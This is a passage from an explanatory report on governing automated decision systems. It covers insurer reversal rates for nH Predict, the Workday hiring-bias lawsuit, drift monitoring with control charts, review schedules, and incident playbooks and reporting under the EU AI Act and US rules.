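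The 90% figure, if correct, is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, not nH Predict's error rate. To calculate an error rate, researchers would have to compare its predictions with the care patients turned out to need, including patients who never appealed.

The plaintiffs' other widely repeated figure, that about 0.2% of patients appeal, comes from research on plans people buy on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Appeals are much more common in Medicare Advantage.

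### The inspector general's figures

The best evidence on these appeals comes from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examines requests from June 2024 for prior authorisation, the insurer's advance approval, for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The study covers 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed (2026).

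The insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed against 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Out of every 100 refusals:

| What happened | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Someone appealed and the insurer reversed its decision | 17 |
| Someone appealed and the insurer did not reverse its decision | 1 |
| Nobody appealed | 82 |

naviHealth handled half of all the requests. It refused 14%, compared with 11% where insurers processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed refusals, according to Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

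Patients and hospitals are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the share of wrong decisions among the other 82 refusals is probably below 95%. The benefits agency's demands for repayment illustrate how large the gap between appealed and unappealed decisions can be. Of its 3,400 demands, 58% are wrong. Suppose 20% of the people who owe nothing appeal, but 5% of those who do owe money. The agency receives 464 appeals and, if it decides them all correctly, reverses 84%. Among the 2,936 demands that nobody appealed, 53% are wrong.

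Some people with strong cases do not appeal either. They may be too ill, have no family to help, or go home because they cannot risk the bill. The 82 untested refusals could therefore include many mistakes, and the appeal figures alone do not show how many.

In an earlier inspector general review covering many kinds of care, experts found that 13% of prior-authorisation refusals were wrong, according to the American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022). If that rate applied to the 82 untested refusals, about 11 of them would be mistakes, for a total of 28 wrong refusals in every 100. If the rate were 95%, the total would be 95. The 13% rate is probably a poor guide to skilled nursing in 2024, but the gap between 28 and 95 shows how much the total depends on the untested refusals. By reviewing a random sample of 200 of them, doctors could estimate the share of mistakes to within about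 seven percentage points.

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, said the inspector general had ignored the context of refusals, including missing documents and other administrative reasons. If a hospital forgot to send a therapist's notes until the appeal, the insurer's refusal may have been reasonable given the papers it had, but the patient still qualified for the care and had to wait for it. If missing papers explain most of the reversals, insurers could prevent many of them by asking for the papers before they refuse.

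The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and that the high reversal rate raised concerns about the refusals nobody appealed. The office recommended that Medicare's administrators address the problems in the first reviews, but they neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

A reversal rate is also a poor way to compare services, because it does not measure how often insurers refuse requests. In a second report on the same month, the inspector general found that insurers reversed 36% of appealed refusals for long-term acute care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. Both rates were lower than the rate for skilled nursing, but naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation. UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either service, so a high refusal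 rate does not by itself suggest that the tool was involved.

The skilled-nursing study covers prior authorisation in general, whoever handled the request and whatever software they used, so it does not measure the effect of nH Predict. According to UnitedHealth, coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, more than a year before the month in the study. The study also covers only requests for admission, while Lokken and several other plaintiffs complain mainly that the company stopped paying during a stay. The 97% is evidence that naviHealth's first decisions on admission were often reversed on review, but it does not show much about the accuracy of the predictions.

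### Job applicants and *Mobley v. Workday*

Patients know when an insurer has refused coverage, and a hospital may appeal for them. But rejected job applicants often receive a standard email or hear nothing, and rarely learn whether software scored them. Few people have sued over AI screening, and experts think one reason is that many applicants do not know employers use it, according to a Reuters report on Boursorama.

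The most prominent lawsuit is against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use for tasks such as personnel management and payroll. The plaintiff, Mobley, sued in 2023, claiming that the company's applicant recommendation system disadvantaged people because of race, age or disability. He argues that Workday is liable as the employers' agent rather than as his prospective employer, and in July 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

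In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally allowed other people to join the age claim, because Mobley had substantially alleged that Workday used one system to score and screen all of them. More than 15,000 have joined. The court can reverse that decision after seeing more evidence, and each person would then have to continue alone.

The plaintiffs say Workday's tools made or shaped the decisions. According to HR Dive, in their request to include others, they described hundreds of quick rejections, some at hours when people were unlikely to be working. That suggests automation, but the cause could be a simple rule set by the employer, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence.

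In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent everyone affected, including people who have not joined the case. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports their argument that the cost and complexity of the case make individual lawsuits unrealistic. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports their argument that a court can decide once whether the tools' screening logic disadvantages a group, because the tools apply the same logic for different employers. The plaintiffs may not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

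Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed the class on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the age group. Workday calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It argues that employers' recruiters and hiring managers choose whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately. The case concerns three features, which compare applications with a vacancy or find past applicants for new vacancies. Workday says that two companies built them using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products for bias.

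Both accounts could be true of the same vacancy. In the ICO's example, a manager glances at red-rated candidates before rejecting them. The manager formally makes every decision, but the rating largely determines the result. Whether that happened at Workday's customers depends on how recruiters used the scores, which applicants cannot see.

Workday also argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. It points out that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This suggests that applicants can tell little from a rejection, but the tools may still have had an effect. Testing that would require comparing how often each group was rejected with and without the tools. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data disclosed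 in the case do not include it.

A notice like the one Colorado will require would at least tell future applicants that a tool was involved. For the people in this case, the evidence has to come from Workday and its customers. Judge Rita Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. She will consider whether the applicants can pursue their claims together, but will not yet decide whether the tools discriminated against them.

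## When should a system be reviewed again?

An independent review covers the claims, staff and software in place at the time, and all of these change afterwards. The system has drifted when they change enough to make the earlier test results unreliable. This can happen without anyone changing the model, so an agency needs a way to detect drift and a set date for another review even if it detects none.

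### How a sound system goes wrong

The population a system is used on can change. Suppose 10% of the benefits agency's correct claims come from people with irregular income. The model wrongly flags 23% of these claims and 3% of the rest, which gives the average of 5%. If more people take casual work and the share from people with irregular income rises to 20%, the average rises to 7%, and the same model wrongly flags almost 2,000 more people a year.

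Flags can also become less reliable even if the model still wrongly flags 5% of correct claims. If a simpler claim form halves the number of overpayments to 1,000, the model flags 800 of them along with 4,950 correct claims. Only 14% of its flags are then right, down from 25% at launch.

Working practice also changes as experienced caseworkers leave, and those who once recalculated every claim may come to trust the flag. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists feedback between people and AI as under-researched. Workshop participants asked how to document changes in users' behaviour after they work with a system.

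A vendor may replace the model with a new version. Workshop participants named rapid releases as an obstacle, because staff have to check each new feature before they switch it on. Before it adopts a new version, the benefits agency can test it on the 1,000 claims that caseworkers recalculated before launch, which takes almost no staff time. A version with a 9% wrong-flag rate would flag about 88 of the 980 correct claims, against 49 for the old one. This works only if the vendor announces the update, and the test claims go out of date.

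A system can be put to a new use without any change to its software, so error rates would not reveal the new use. The agency might first use scores to choose files for checking, and a year later another team might use the same scores to suspend payments. The error rate would be the same, but each error would do far more harm.

Feedback is harder to spot because the system's flags help produce the evidence that seems to confirm them. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 overpaid claims, and the flags lead staff to 900 in the first and 700 in the second. The agency's records then show almost 30% more overpayments in the first district, and retraining the model on them can widen the gap. Claims that staff choose at random to check do not have this problem, so the agency can use them both to test the model and to retrain it.

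### Why errors stay hidden for months

To know that a flag was wrong, someone has to establish the true outcome. Rao and colleagues cite research that found true outcomes are often late, costly or unavailable once a system is in use.

Suppose an update in January raises the benefits agency's wrong-flag rate from 5% to 9%. The model then wrongly flags about 330 more people a month. Caseworkers clear 60% of these flags, and the agency demands money from the other 130 or so people. Suppose also that a fifth of the people wrongly asked for money appeal and win, and that an appeal takes five months. Successful appeals then begin to rise in June, from about 33 a month to 59. By the end of that month, the update has caused nearly 2,000 extra wrong flags and almost 800 extra wrongful demands.

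Some outcomes never become known. An employer does not find out how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and the benefits agency never checks most of the claims its model passes. In medicine, outcomes can take a long time to appear, as with the two-year follow-up in the Swedish breast-screening trial.

While it waits, the agency can watch figures it has immediately, such as the share of claims with missing wage data, the mix of claimants, the number of flags and the proportion that caseworkers clear. Any of these can change for harmless reasons, so a change is only a reason to look more closely.

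### Three rhythms of review

| Rhythm | What it catches best | What it can miss | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Sudden changes in something the agency measures | Slow drift, new uses | Daily flag counts and a monthly sample |
| Scheduled review | Slow drift, and whether the system is still worth its cost | Faults that begin soon after the review | A yearly review of error rates by group, costs and appeals |
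| Early review after an event | Changes that somebody knows about | Changes that nobody reports | A test before a vendor's update goes live |

If an agency relies only on a yearly review, an update made the week after it could lead to about 3,900 extra people being wrongly flagged before anyone checked. Monitoring alone would show that error rates were steady, but not whether the agency should still be using the model. Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring frequency as an open question, so each agency has to choose its own based on the size of error it wants to catch and the staff time it can spare.

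### A control chart for wrong flags

A control chart plots a count over time against a limit that the count would rarely exceed by chance. Suppose staff recalculate randomly drawn claims each month, flagged or not, until they have found 400 correct ones. If the model wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, it will have flagged about 20 of the 400.

The number varies from month to month by chance, with a standard deviation of the square root of 400 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 4.4. A common rule sets the limit three standard deviations above the average. Here the limit is just over 33, so the alarm sounds at 34. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs about once in 480 months, or 40 years. An agency that ran 20 such charts would get one about every two years.

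If an update raises the rate to 9%, the expected count is 36, so the alarm has about a two-in-three chance of sounding in the first month and about a nine-in-ten chance of sounding within two months.

Small changes are much harder to catch. If the rate rises to 6%, the chance of an alarm is under 3% a month, and the average wait is about three years. The model would wrongly flag 980 more people each year. The scheduled review can catch more of these changes by adding up the year's samples. Among 4,800 correct claims, the agency expects 240 flags, and the same three-deviation rule sets the alarm at 286. At a 6% rate, the yearly total would trigger an alarm slightly more than half the time, while the monthly chart would do so during the year less than a third of the time.

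The chart is expensive, because a proper recalculation takes two hours:

| Correct claims checked each month | Alarm sounds at | Chance of an alarm each month if the rate is 9% | Average wait | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 34 | 66% | 1.5 months | 9,800 |
| 100 | 12 | 19% | 5.3 months | 2,450 |

The larger sample needs about six full-time caseworkers, on top of the eight who check flags. The smaller sample needs one and a half, but it means a longer wait, which would affect more than 1,200 additional people at 330 extra wrong flags a month.

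Counting all flags takes no extra work and would catch this update faster. The monthly total would jump from about 540 to 870, far more than chance would explain. But a higher count could mean either that the model is making more mistakes or that it is finding more overpayments. If the agency always flags a fixed number of the highest-scoring claims, the count will not change. A reasonable compromise is to count flags daily, check 100 correct claims a month, and enlarge the sample as soon as either figure looks unusual.

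The average can also hide a growing gap between groups. If the wrong-flag rate rose from 11% to 15% in the minority group and fell from 3.5% to 2.5% among everyone else, the overall rate would stay at 5%. The agency therefore needs a separate chart for each group. Only about 80 of the 400 claims would come from the minority group, so the agency may have to combine several months of data to see a change.

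### What the federal memorandum requires

The Office of Management and Budget requires US federal agencies to monitor high-impact AI with testing and periodic human review "where feasible". The monitoring must be designed to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data or the context of its use.

The memorandum sets no interval for the reassessment schedule in the impact assessment, so an agency could write "every five years". The schedule must also address any "significant modification", which means an update to the AI, or to the conditions or context in which the agency uses it, that meaningfully alters its impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. A significant change of purpose counts, such as using the benefits model to suspend payments.

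The definition depends on the effect of a change, so the agency has to test a new version even if the vendor calls the update minor. Gradual changes in the population, such as more claimants taking casual work, fit the definition less well because nobody has updated the system. Only the agency's monitoring and scheduled reviews would detect them.

A Chief AI Officer who waives a safeguard must certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly. The memorandum does not require yearly certification of a decision that a system is not high-impact, although that decision removes all the safeguards.

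### Post-market monitoring in the EU

Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Deployers must monitor the system and tell the provider about risks. This arrangement makes sense for a product with many customers, because the provider can compare them. But deployers hold the records of appeals and recalculated claims, so a provider learns little about errors if its customers send nothing back.

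The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept that duty and requires the European Commission to issue guidance, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for listed uses begin. Providers no longer have to follow a Commission template (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). This spares companies some paperwork, but plans in different formats will be harder for regulators to compare.

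Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists monitoring and incident reporting requirements as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in products such as medical devices. The rules that classify those products as high-risk start two years later, so it is unclear what providers must do in the meantime.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, unless the first assessment already covered the change. The Act does not set a yearly review. Older systems stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, so a company that sells an old hiring tool has a reason not to redesign it, even if a redesign would reduce its errors.

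### Colorado's repealed annual assessments

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and within 90 days of any intentional and substantial modification, but the duty never took effect. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* reports that the legislature postponed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, and the governor signed the replacement on 14 May.

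Employers and technology companies had objected that the law was complex and hard to put into practice. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* also points to wider concern about over-regulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. The objection to annual assessments has some force, because they cost much the same whether or not anything has changed, and a company could complete one without measuring an error rate.

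*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the US privacy group EPIC, criticizes the replacement law for removing important safety and testing requirements. The individual rights in the new law can correct a decision about one person, but a rejected applicant cannot see that a tool's error rate has nearly doubled since the spring. Only someone with many applicants' results can see that, and the new law does not require anyone to check.

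Goodwin expects many companies to keep assessing their systems. Under the new law, courts divide liability for discrimination between developer and deployer according to fault, and neither can pass its share to the other by contract. Each therefore has a reason to keep evidence of its own tests. That incentive is weakest where a lawsuit is unlikely, such as when applicants do not know that software scored them. Other laws, such as the Colorado Privacy Act, may require an assessment.

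The new law keeps one trigger. From January 2027, developers must tell deployers within a reasonable time about material updates and about changes to a tool's intended use, limitations or risk controls. An employer that receives this notice does not have to retest the tool. Because the annual duty never operated, there is no record of what problems it would have caught.

US bank regulators have also moved away from fixed intervals. In October 2025 the OCC (2025), which supervises national banks, told small local banks that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year. In April 2026 the regulators replaced their 2011 guidance for all banks. The consultancy Patomak reports in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* that regulators no longer expect an annual review, although banks may keep one for their most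 important models. The new guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

This approach lets a bank with hundreds of models spend its time on the few that could do serious damage, provided it chooses them well. A model that has little effect on the bank's balance sheet may still determine whether someone gets a loan.

### Triggers to write down in advance

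Staff can usually think of an innocent explanation for a strange number. Some workshop participants quoted by Rao and colleagues said the plan was unclear once a monitor detected an anomaly. An agency can avoid both problems by agreeing the triggers for a new review before launch and making one named person responsible for each, with a deputy for absences.

| Trigger | Who must act | First step |
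|---|---|---|
| 34 or more wrong flags in the monthly sample of 400 | Head of the monitoring team | Start the incident playbook the same day |
| The vendor announces a new version | Contract manager | Run the test claims before the agency switches over |
| Someone proposes a new use or a new type of claim | The manager who proposes it | Update the impact assessment and get a new review before starting |
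| The benefit rules, claim form or wage data change | Policy lead | Test the model on claims made under the new arrangements |
| The same fault causes ten successful appeals in a month | Appeals manager | Send the cases to the independent reviewer |
| Staff hours fall below the level needed for two hours per flag | Caseworkers' team leader | Hold the extra flags, with no effect on payments |
| Another customer reports a serious fault in the same product | Contract manager | Ask the vendor whether the agency's version has it |

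The right thresholds depend on the organization. Ten appeals a month could be too many for a small agency, and a hospital would want to act on a single death. The person who acts on a trigger should not need permission from the official who relies on the model for savings, though that official can decide later whether to resume using it.

### Expiry dates

A schedule sets the date of the next review. An expiry date also ends permission to use the system if nobody carries out that review. Without an expiry date, the system runs until somebody makes the case for stopping it, so adding one shifts the burden to the official who wants to keep the system.

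The yearly certification of federal waivers and New York City's yearly audit of hiring tools both work much like expiry dates. The memorandum sets no end date for a federal official's signed acceptance of a high-impact system's risk. It also sets no maximum length for the pilots it exempts, so a pilot with no written end date could run for years.

If the benefits agency's wrong-flag rate had risen to 9%, the model would be flagging 10,420 claims a year, and only 15% of the flags would be right. Checking them properly would take 13 caseworkers instead of eight. Renewing the approval could make an official compare these figures with those from the first approval and see that the original justification no longer held, which a dashboard of this month's figures might not show.

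Officials can renew an approval without thinking, just as caseworkers can confirm a flag without reading the file. A renewal form should therefore require the past year's error rates for each group, the number of successful appeals and the staff hours, and someone other than the original signatory should approve it. Missing the deadline should also have a consequence, since several agencies missed the April 2026 federal deadline without reporting that they had switched anything off. The benefits agency could set its software to stop sending flags to caseworkers once an approval expires, until an official records a new one.

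Stopping a system suddenly can itself cause harm. If a hospital's sepsis alert lapsed overnight because a committee had not met, patients could suffer, so the hospital might allow one short extension signed by a senior doctor. A lapse would do less harm at the benefits agency. Its model finds about 133 overpayments a month and the old method found 100, so in a month without the model the agency would find about 33 fewer, provided that staff can still select claims the old way.

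## What does an incident playbook contain?

An incident playbook sets out who does what, and by when, once someone suspects an incident. In the first working days of March, the benefits agency's monitoring team finds 37 wrong flags in its February sample of 400 correct claims, above the alarm threshold of 34. The January sample had 32, and the vendor had installed an update at the start of that month. The agency needs to have its playbook ready already, because each working day of delay means about 14 more wrongful demands for repayment.

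### How an AI incident differs from a break-in

Most organisations already have a plan for computer break-ins, and much of it also applies to AI incidents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its guidance on security incidents in April 2025. The 2012 version described a cycle of phases, from preparation through detection and containment to lessons learned. The revision follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Organisations govern, identify and protect to prepare for incidents, and detect, respond and recover to handle them. They apply lessons as they learn them, without waiting for the incident to end.

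An AI playbook needs the same named roles and care with evidence as a cybersecurity playbook, and staff must likewise contain a problem before anyone can fully explain it. Detection is different because an intruder usually leaves some trace, such as a strange login, while a faulty model can run exactly as its developer built it and produce no error message. No single flag looks suspicious either, since about three in four of the model's flags were already wrong before the update. Staff can notice the problem only from the total, which is 37 flags when they expected about 20.

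Recovery differs even more. After a break-in, staff remove the intruder and restore the backup. After an AI fault, restoring the old model does nothing for people who have already received a demand, because each demand stands until someone reopens the case. An AI playbook therefore needs a look-back, in which staff re-examine past decisions to find and compensate the people the fault harmed.

In the EU, some deployers will have to write part of the playbook for their fundamental rights impact assessment. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission is taking comments on a draft template for that assessment until 15 January 2027.

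### What counts as an incident

The playbook should start with a definition of an incident that staff can apply within minutes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a useful one, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reproduces. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. If harm is possible but has not happened, the OECD calls the event an AI hazard.

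The phrase "series of events" covers the benefits agency's incident, which consists of hundreds of wrong flags that each look ordinary. The playbook should also cover hazards, because a bad update does the agency little harm if staff catch it before the first letter goes out.

Each organisation has to set its own severity levels. The benefits agency could use four:

| Level | Example | Response |
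|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Payments that people live on have stopped, or the errors fall mainly on one group | Stop all effects at once and call the head of the agency |
| 2, serious | People have received wrongful demands that the agency can still reverse | Stop letters within the hour and start a look-back |
| 3, moderate | Caseworkers cleared the extra wrong flags, so claimants lost only time | Hold new flags and decide within a day |
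| 4, hazard | A test exposed the fault before the new version went live | Keep the old version and tell the vendor |

The March alarm is at Level 2. It moves to Level 1 if the agency has been deducting the money from people's benefits and some of them can't pay their rent. Staff should choose the level based on the worst plausible reading of the evidence, because 37 flags in 400 claims are consistent with a true wrong-flag rate from about 6% to 12%. One person should be able to raise the level, but two should have to agree to lower it. The number of people affected is a poor guide by itself, since one wrongful arrest can be worse than 500 needless checks.

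### Who can stop the system

The playbook names an incident lead with the authority to stop the system, a technical lead who secures the evidence, and a deputy for each. It lists phone numbers where they can be reached at night.

The agency can accept some false alarms. Stopping for a day without good reason delays the roughly six justified demands it sends on a normal working day, whereas running the faulty version for a day sends 14 people a demand for money they do not owe.

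Staff with the authority to stop the system also need a working way to do it. If the vendor hosts the model, only the vendor's engineers may be able to turn it off, and they may be off duty. The agency therefore needs its own control, such as a setting that keeps flags from reaching the software that prints letters.

### Logs and model versions

Before anyone repairs anything, the technical lead copies both versions of the model, the settings, the incoming data and the logs, and suspends automatic deletion. The logs have to cover how people used the model's output as well as the model itself. Infor.pl, a Polish legal news site, explains in *Nie każdy błąd AI można naprawić. Przepisy przewidują poważne incydenty i procedury* that an investigation may need to reconstruct what data the system received, what it produced, who saw the result, how they interpreted it and what they did next. The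 benefits agency therefore has to link each flag to a model version, a caseworker's decision and a letter.

Fixing a bug soon after an incident may destroy the evidence of what caused it. Article 73 of the EU AI Act therefore requires providers to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft guidance lists such alterations, including software updates and configuration changes to the parts involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files.

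Under the Act, deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is enough for a fault found after two months, but not for slow drift found only in a yearly review. The agency should keep its logs longer, within the limits of data protection law, and its contract should require the vendor to keep old versions.

### Containment

| Option | When it works | Effect in the benefits agency |
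|---|---|---|
| Hold the effects: the model runs, but nobody acts on its flags | Whenever the agency controls what follows a flag | No new letters or deductions within the hour |
| Roll back to the previous version | If the agency has a working copy and the update caused the fault | The wrong-flag rate returns to 5% |
| Return to manual selection | If staff still know how to do it | Staff find about 33 fewer overpayments a month |

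The first step should be to hold the effects of the model's flags, because this is easy to undo and leaves the model unchanged. Meanwhile, the model keeps producing flags that the technical lead can study.

Rolling back to the old version won't fix the problem if the cause is a change in the claims or the wage data. The agency can check this in an afternoon. Staff recalculated 800 correct claims for the January and February samples, and the new version flagged 69 of them. The technical lead runs the old version on the same 800. If it flags about 40, the update caused the problem and a rollback will help. If it flags close to 69, the old version is failing too, and the agency has to select claims by hand until it finds out why.

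### When Article 73 requires a report

The contract manager should tell the vendor on the first day of an incident, whatever the law requires, because other customers may be running the same version. In the EU, some incidents must also be reported to the authorities.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* reproduces the rule. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

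- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The outer limits run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident, or the deployer where applicable:

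| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. If the facts are still unclear, the provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later. Security rules set shorter deadlines. Since September 2026, manufacturers of connected products have had to give an early warning of severe security incidents within 24 hours, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*.

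For the benefits agency, the third outcome on the list, a breach of rights, matters most. The Act does not explicitly require the breach to be serious, but under the Commission's narrow reading, only breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale" would be reportable, such as a hiring system that excludes applicants because of ethnicity or gender. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) takes this to mean that one-off or minor violations fall outside the reporting duty.

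Whether the wrong flags meet that standard may depend on who received them. Suppose the model still had the old gap between groups, and the update raised both groups' wrong-flag rates in proportion. Among people with correct claims, about 20% of the minority group would then be wrongly flagged, compared with 6% of everyone else. That is much closer to the Commission's examples of discrimination than an error that affects everyone equally.

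A caseworker's approval does not exempt an incident from the rule. The Commission's examples of indirect harm include a lender refusing a loan because a scoring system wrongly rated the applicant as unreliable. The Commission excludes harm caused by users' "unexpected errors", so a vendor could blame caseworkers for confirming wrong flags. That argument looks weak because the Act names automation bias as something overseers must watch for, which makes such errors foreseeable.

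The Commission's test of causation fits statistical harm badly. Under the test, a malfunction caused a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Caseworkers clear 60% of wrong flags, so the agency sent about 590 wrongful demands over the two months. About 260 of them resulted from the update, and the other 330 would have gone out under the old version too. The chance that the update caused any one claimant's wrongful demand is therefore 44%, which is too low to meet the test, even though the update harmed about 260 people.

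The answer changes if each wrong flag counts as an incident, because the model then caused all 590 demands. The Commission does list misclassifications among its examples. This reading is also safer for a vendor, because errors the system was already making can't hide a real fault.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, make the related criticism that the draft assumes each incident is a single event caused by one system. It therefore overlooks harm that builds up over many events or comes from several systems interacting. One of their examples is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without any agreement between sellers.

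### What developers and deployers must do

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the provider should answer the authorities within 24 hours. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, such as a recall or a ban on sales, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

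A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. An agency that built its own model has the duties of both provider and deployer from the start.

Where another EU law already requires an equivalent report, as the network security rules do, Article 73 requires reports only for breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to medical devices. The EU's Digital Omnibus also sends some reports to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority, mainly where one company developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model.

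### Is the guidance final, and when does the duty start?

The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The draft has gaps, including a passage on when to involve notified bodies that stops mid-sentence. The Commission had not published a final version by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and there has been no sign of one since. Details such as the 24-hour limits could still change, but the 15-, 10- and 2-day limits are in the Act itself. Spain's AI supervisor has meanwhile issued its own reporting guide, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*.

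The starting date for the provider's duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 is unclear, as it is for monitoring. The Digital Omnibus postponed the deployer's duty to pass on news of an incident but did not explicitly postpone Article 73. Digital Policy Alert treats the provider's duty as already in force for some products. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives it the same dates as the other high-risk rules, which are 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

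For a benefits model, 2 December 2027 is the sensible date to plan for, unless the 2030 deadline for public authorities' older systems applies. The agency also needs to find out where it would send a report, because only a few member states had told the Commission about their contact points by the summer of 2026.

### The OECD framework and the US memorandum

The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025, with 29 criteria for describing an incident. The Commission wants its own rules to align with the framework where possible. The US memorandum M-25-21 instead orders agencies to safely discontinue high-impact AI that does not comply with the required practices.

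| | Article 73 | OECD framework | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious harm involving a high-risk system | Any AI incident | Missing safeguards, whether or not anyone suffered harm |
| Who acts | Provider, with help from the deployer | Anyone who adopts the framework | The federal agency |
| Main action | Report and investigate | Record the facts in a comparable form | Stop using the system safely |
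| Time limit | 15, 10 or 2 days | None | None for a particular incident |

Under the memorandum, a US agency could have to switch off a harmless system because nobody had completed its independent review, but it would have no duty to report the incident outside the agency if a compliant system harmed people. Article 73's weakness is that it does not require anyone to inform the people affected.

### The look-back

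In the two months after the update, the model produced about 1,740 flags:

| | Wrong flags | Right flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker cleared the flag | 880 | 30 | 910 |
| Agency sent a demand | 590 | 240 | 830 |
| Total | 1,470 | 270 | 1,740 |

The update added about 650 wrong flags, but nothing in the files distinguishes them from the 820 that the old version would have produced. The technical lead could run the old version on all 1,740 claims and list those that only the new version flagged, so that staff can decide which files to open first. The look-back should still cover all 1,740 claims, because people the old version would also have wrongly flagged owe nothing either. If staff reviewed only the listed claims, about 330 wrongful demands would stand.

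Staff should review the 830 demands first, starting with people who are already repaying. The 910 cleared flags can wait because nobody asked those people for money, but staff still have to review them. A check may have delayed a payment, and a flag left on file could end up in the model's next set of training data.

At two hours a claim, reviewing the 830 demands takes about 1,660 hours, and reviewing all 1,740 flags takes about 3,480. A caseworker who did not make the original decision should do each recalculation. If these caseworkers clear 90% of the wrong flags, as in the earlier examples, the look-back cancels about 530 wrongful demands and misses about 60, so appeals have to stay open.

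The agency could also cancel all 830 demands at once. It would write off 240 genuine debts and save 1,660 hours, or about seven hours per genuine debt. If the average overpayment is less than the cost of seven hours of a caseworker's time, cancelling everything is cheaper as well as faster. For larger debts the agency would probably recalculate the amounts, but it should suspend collection in the meantime.

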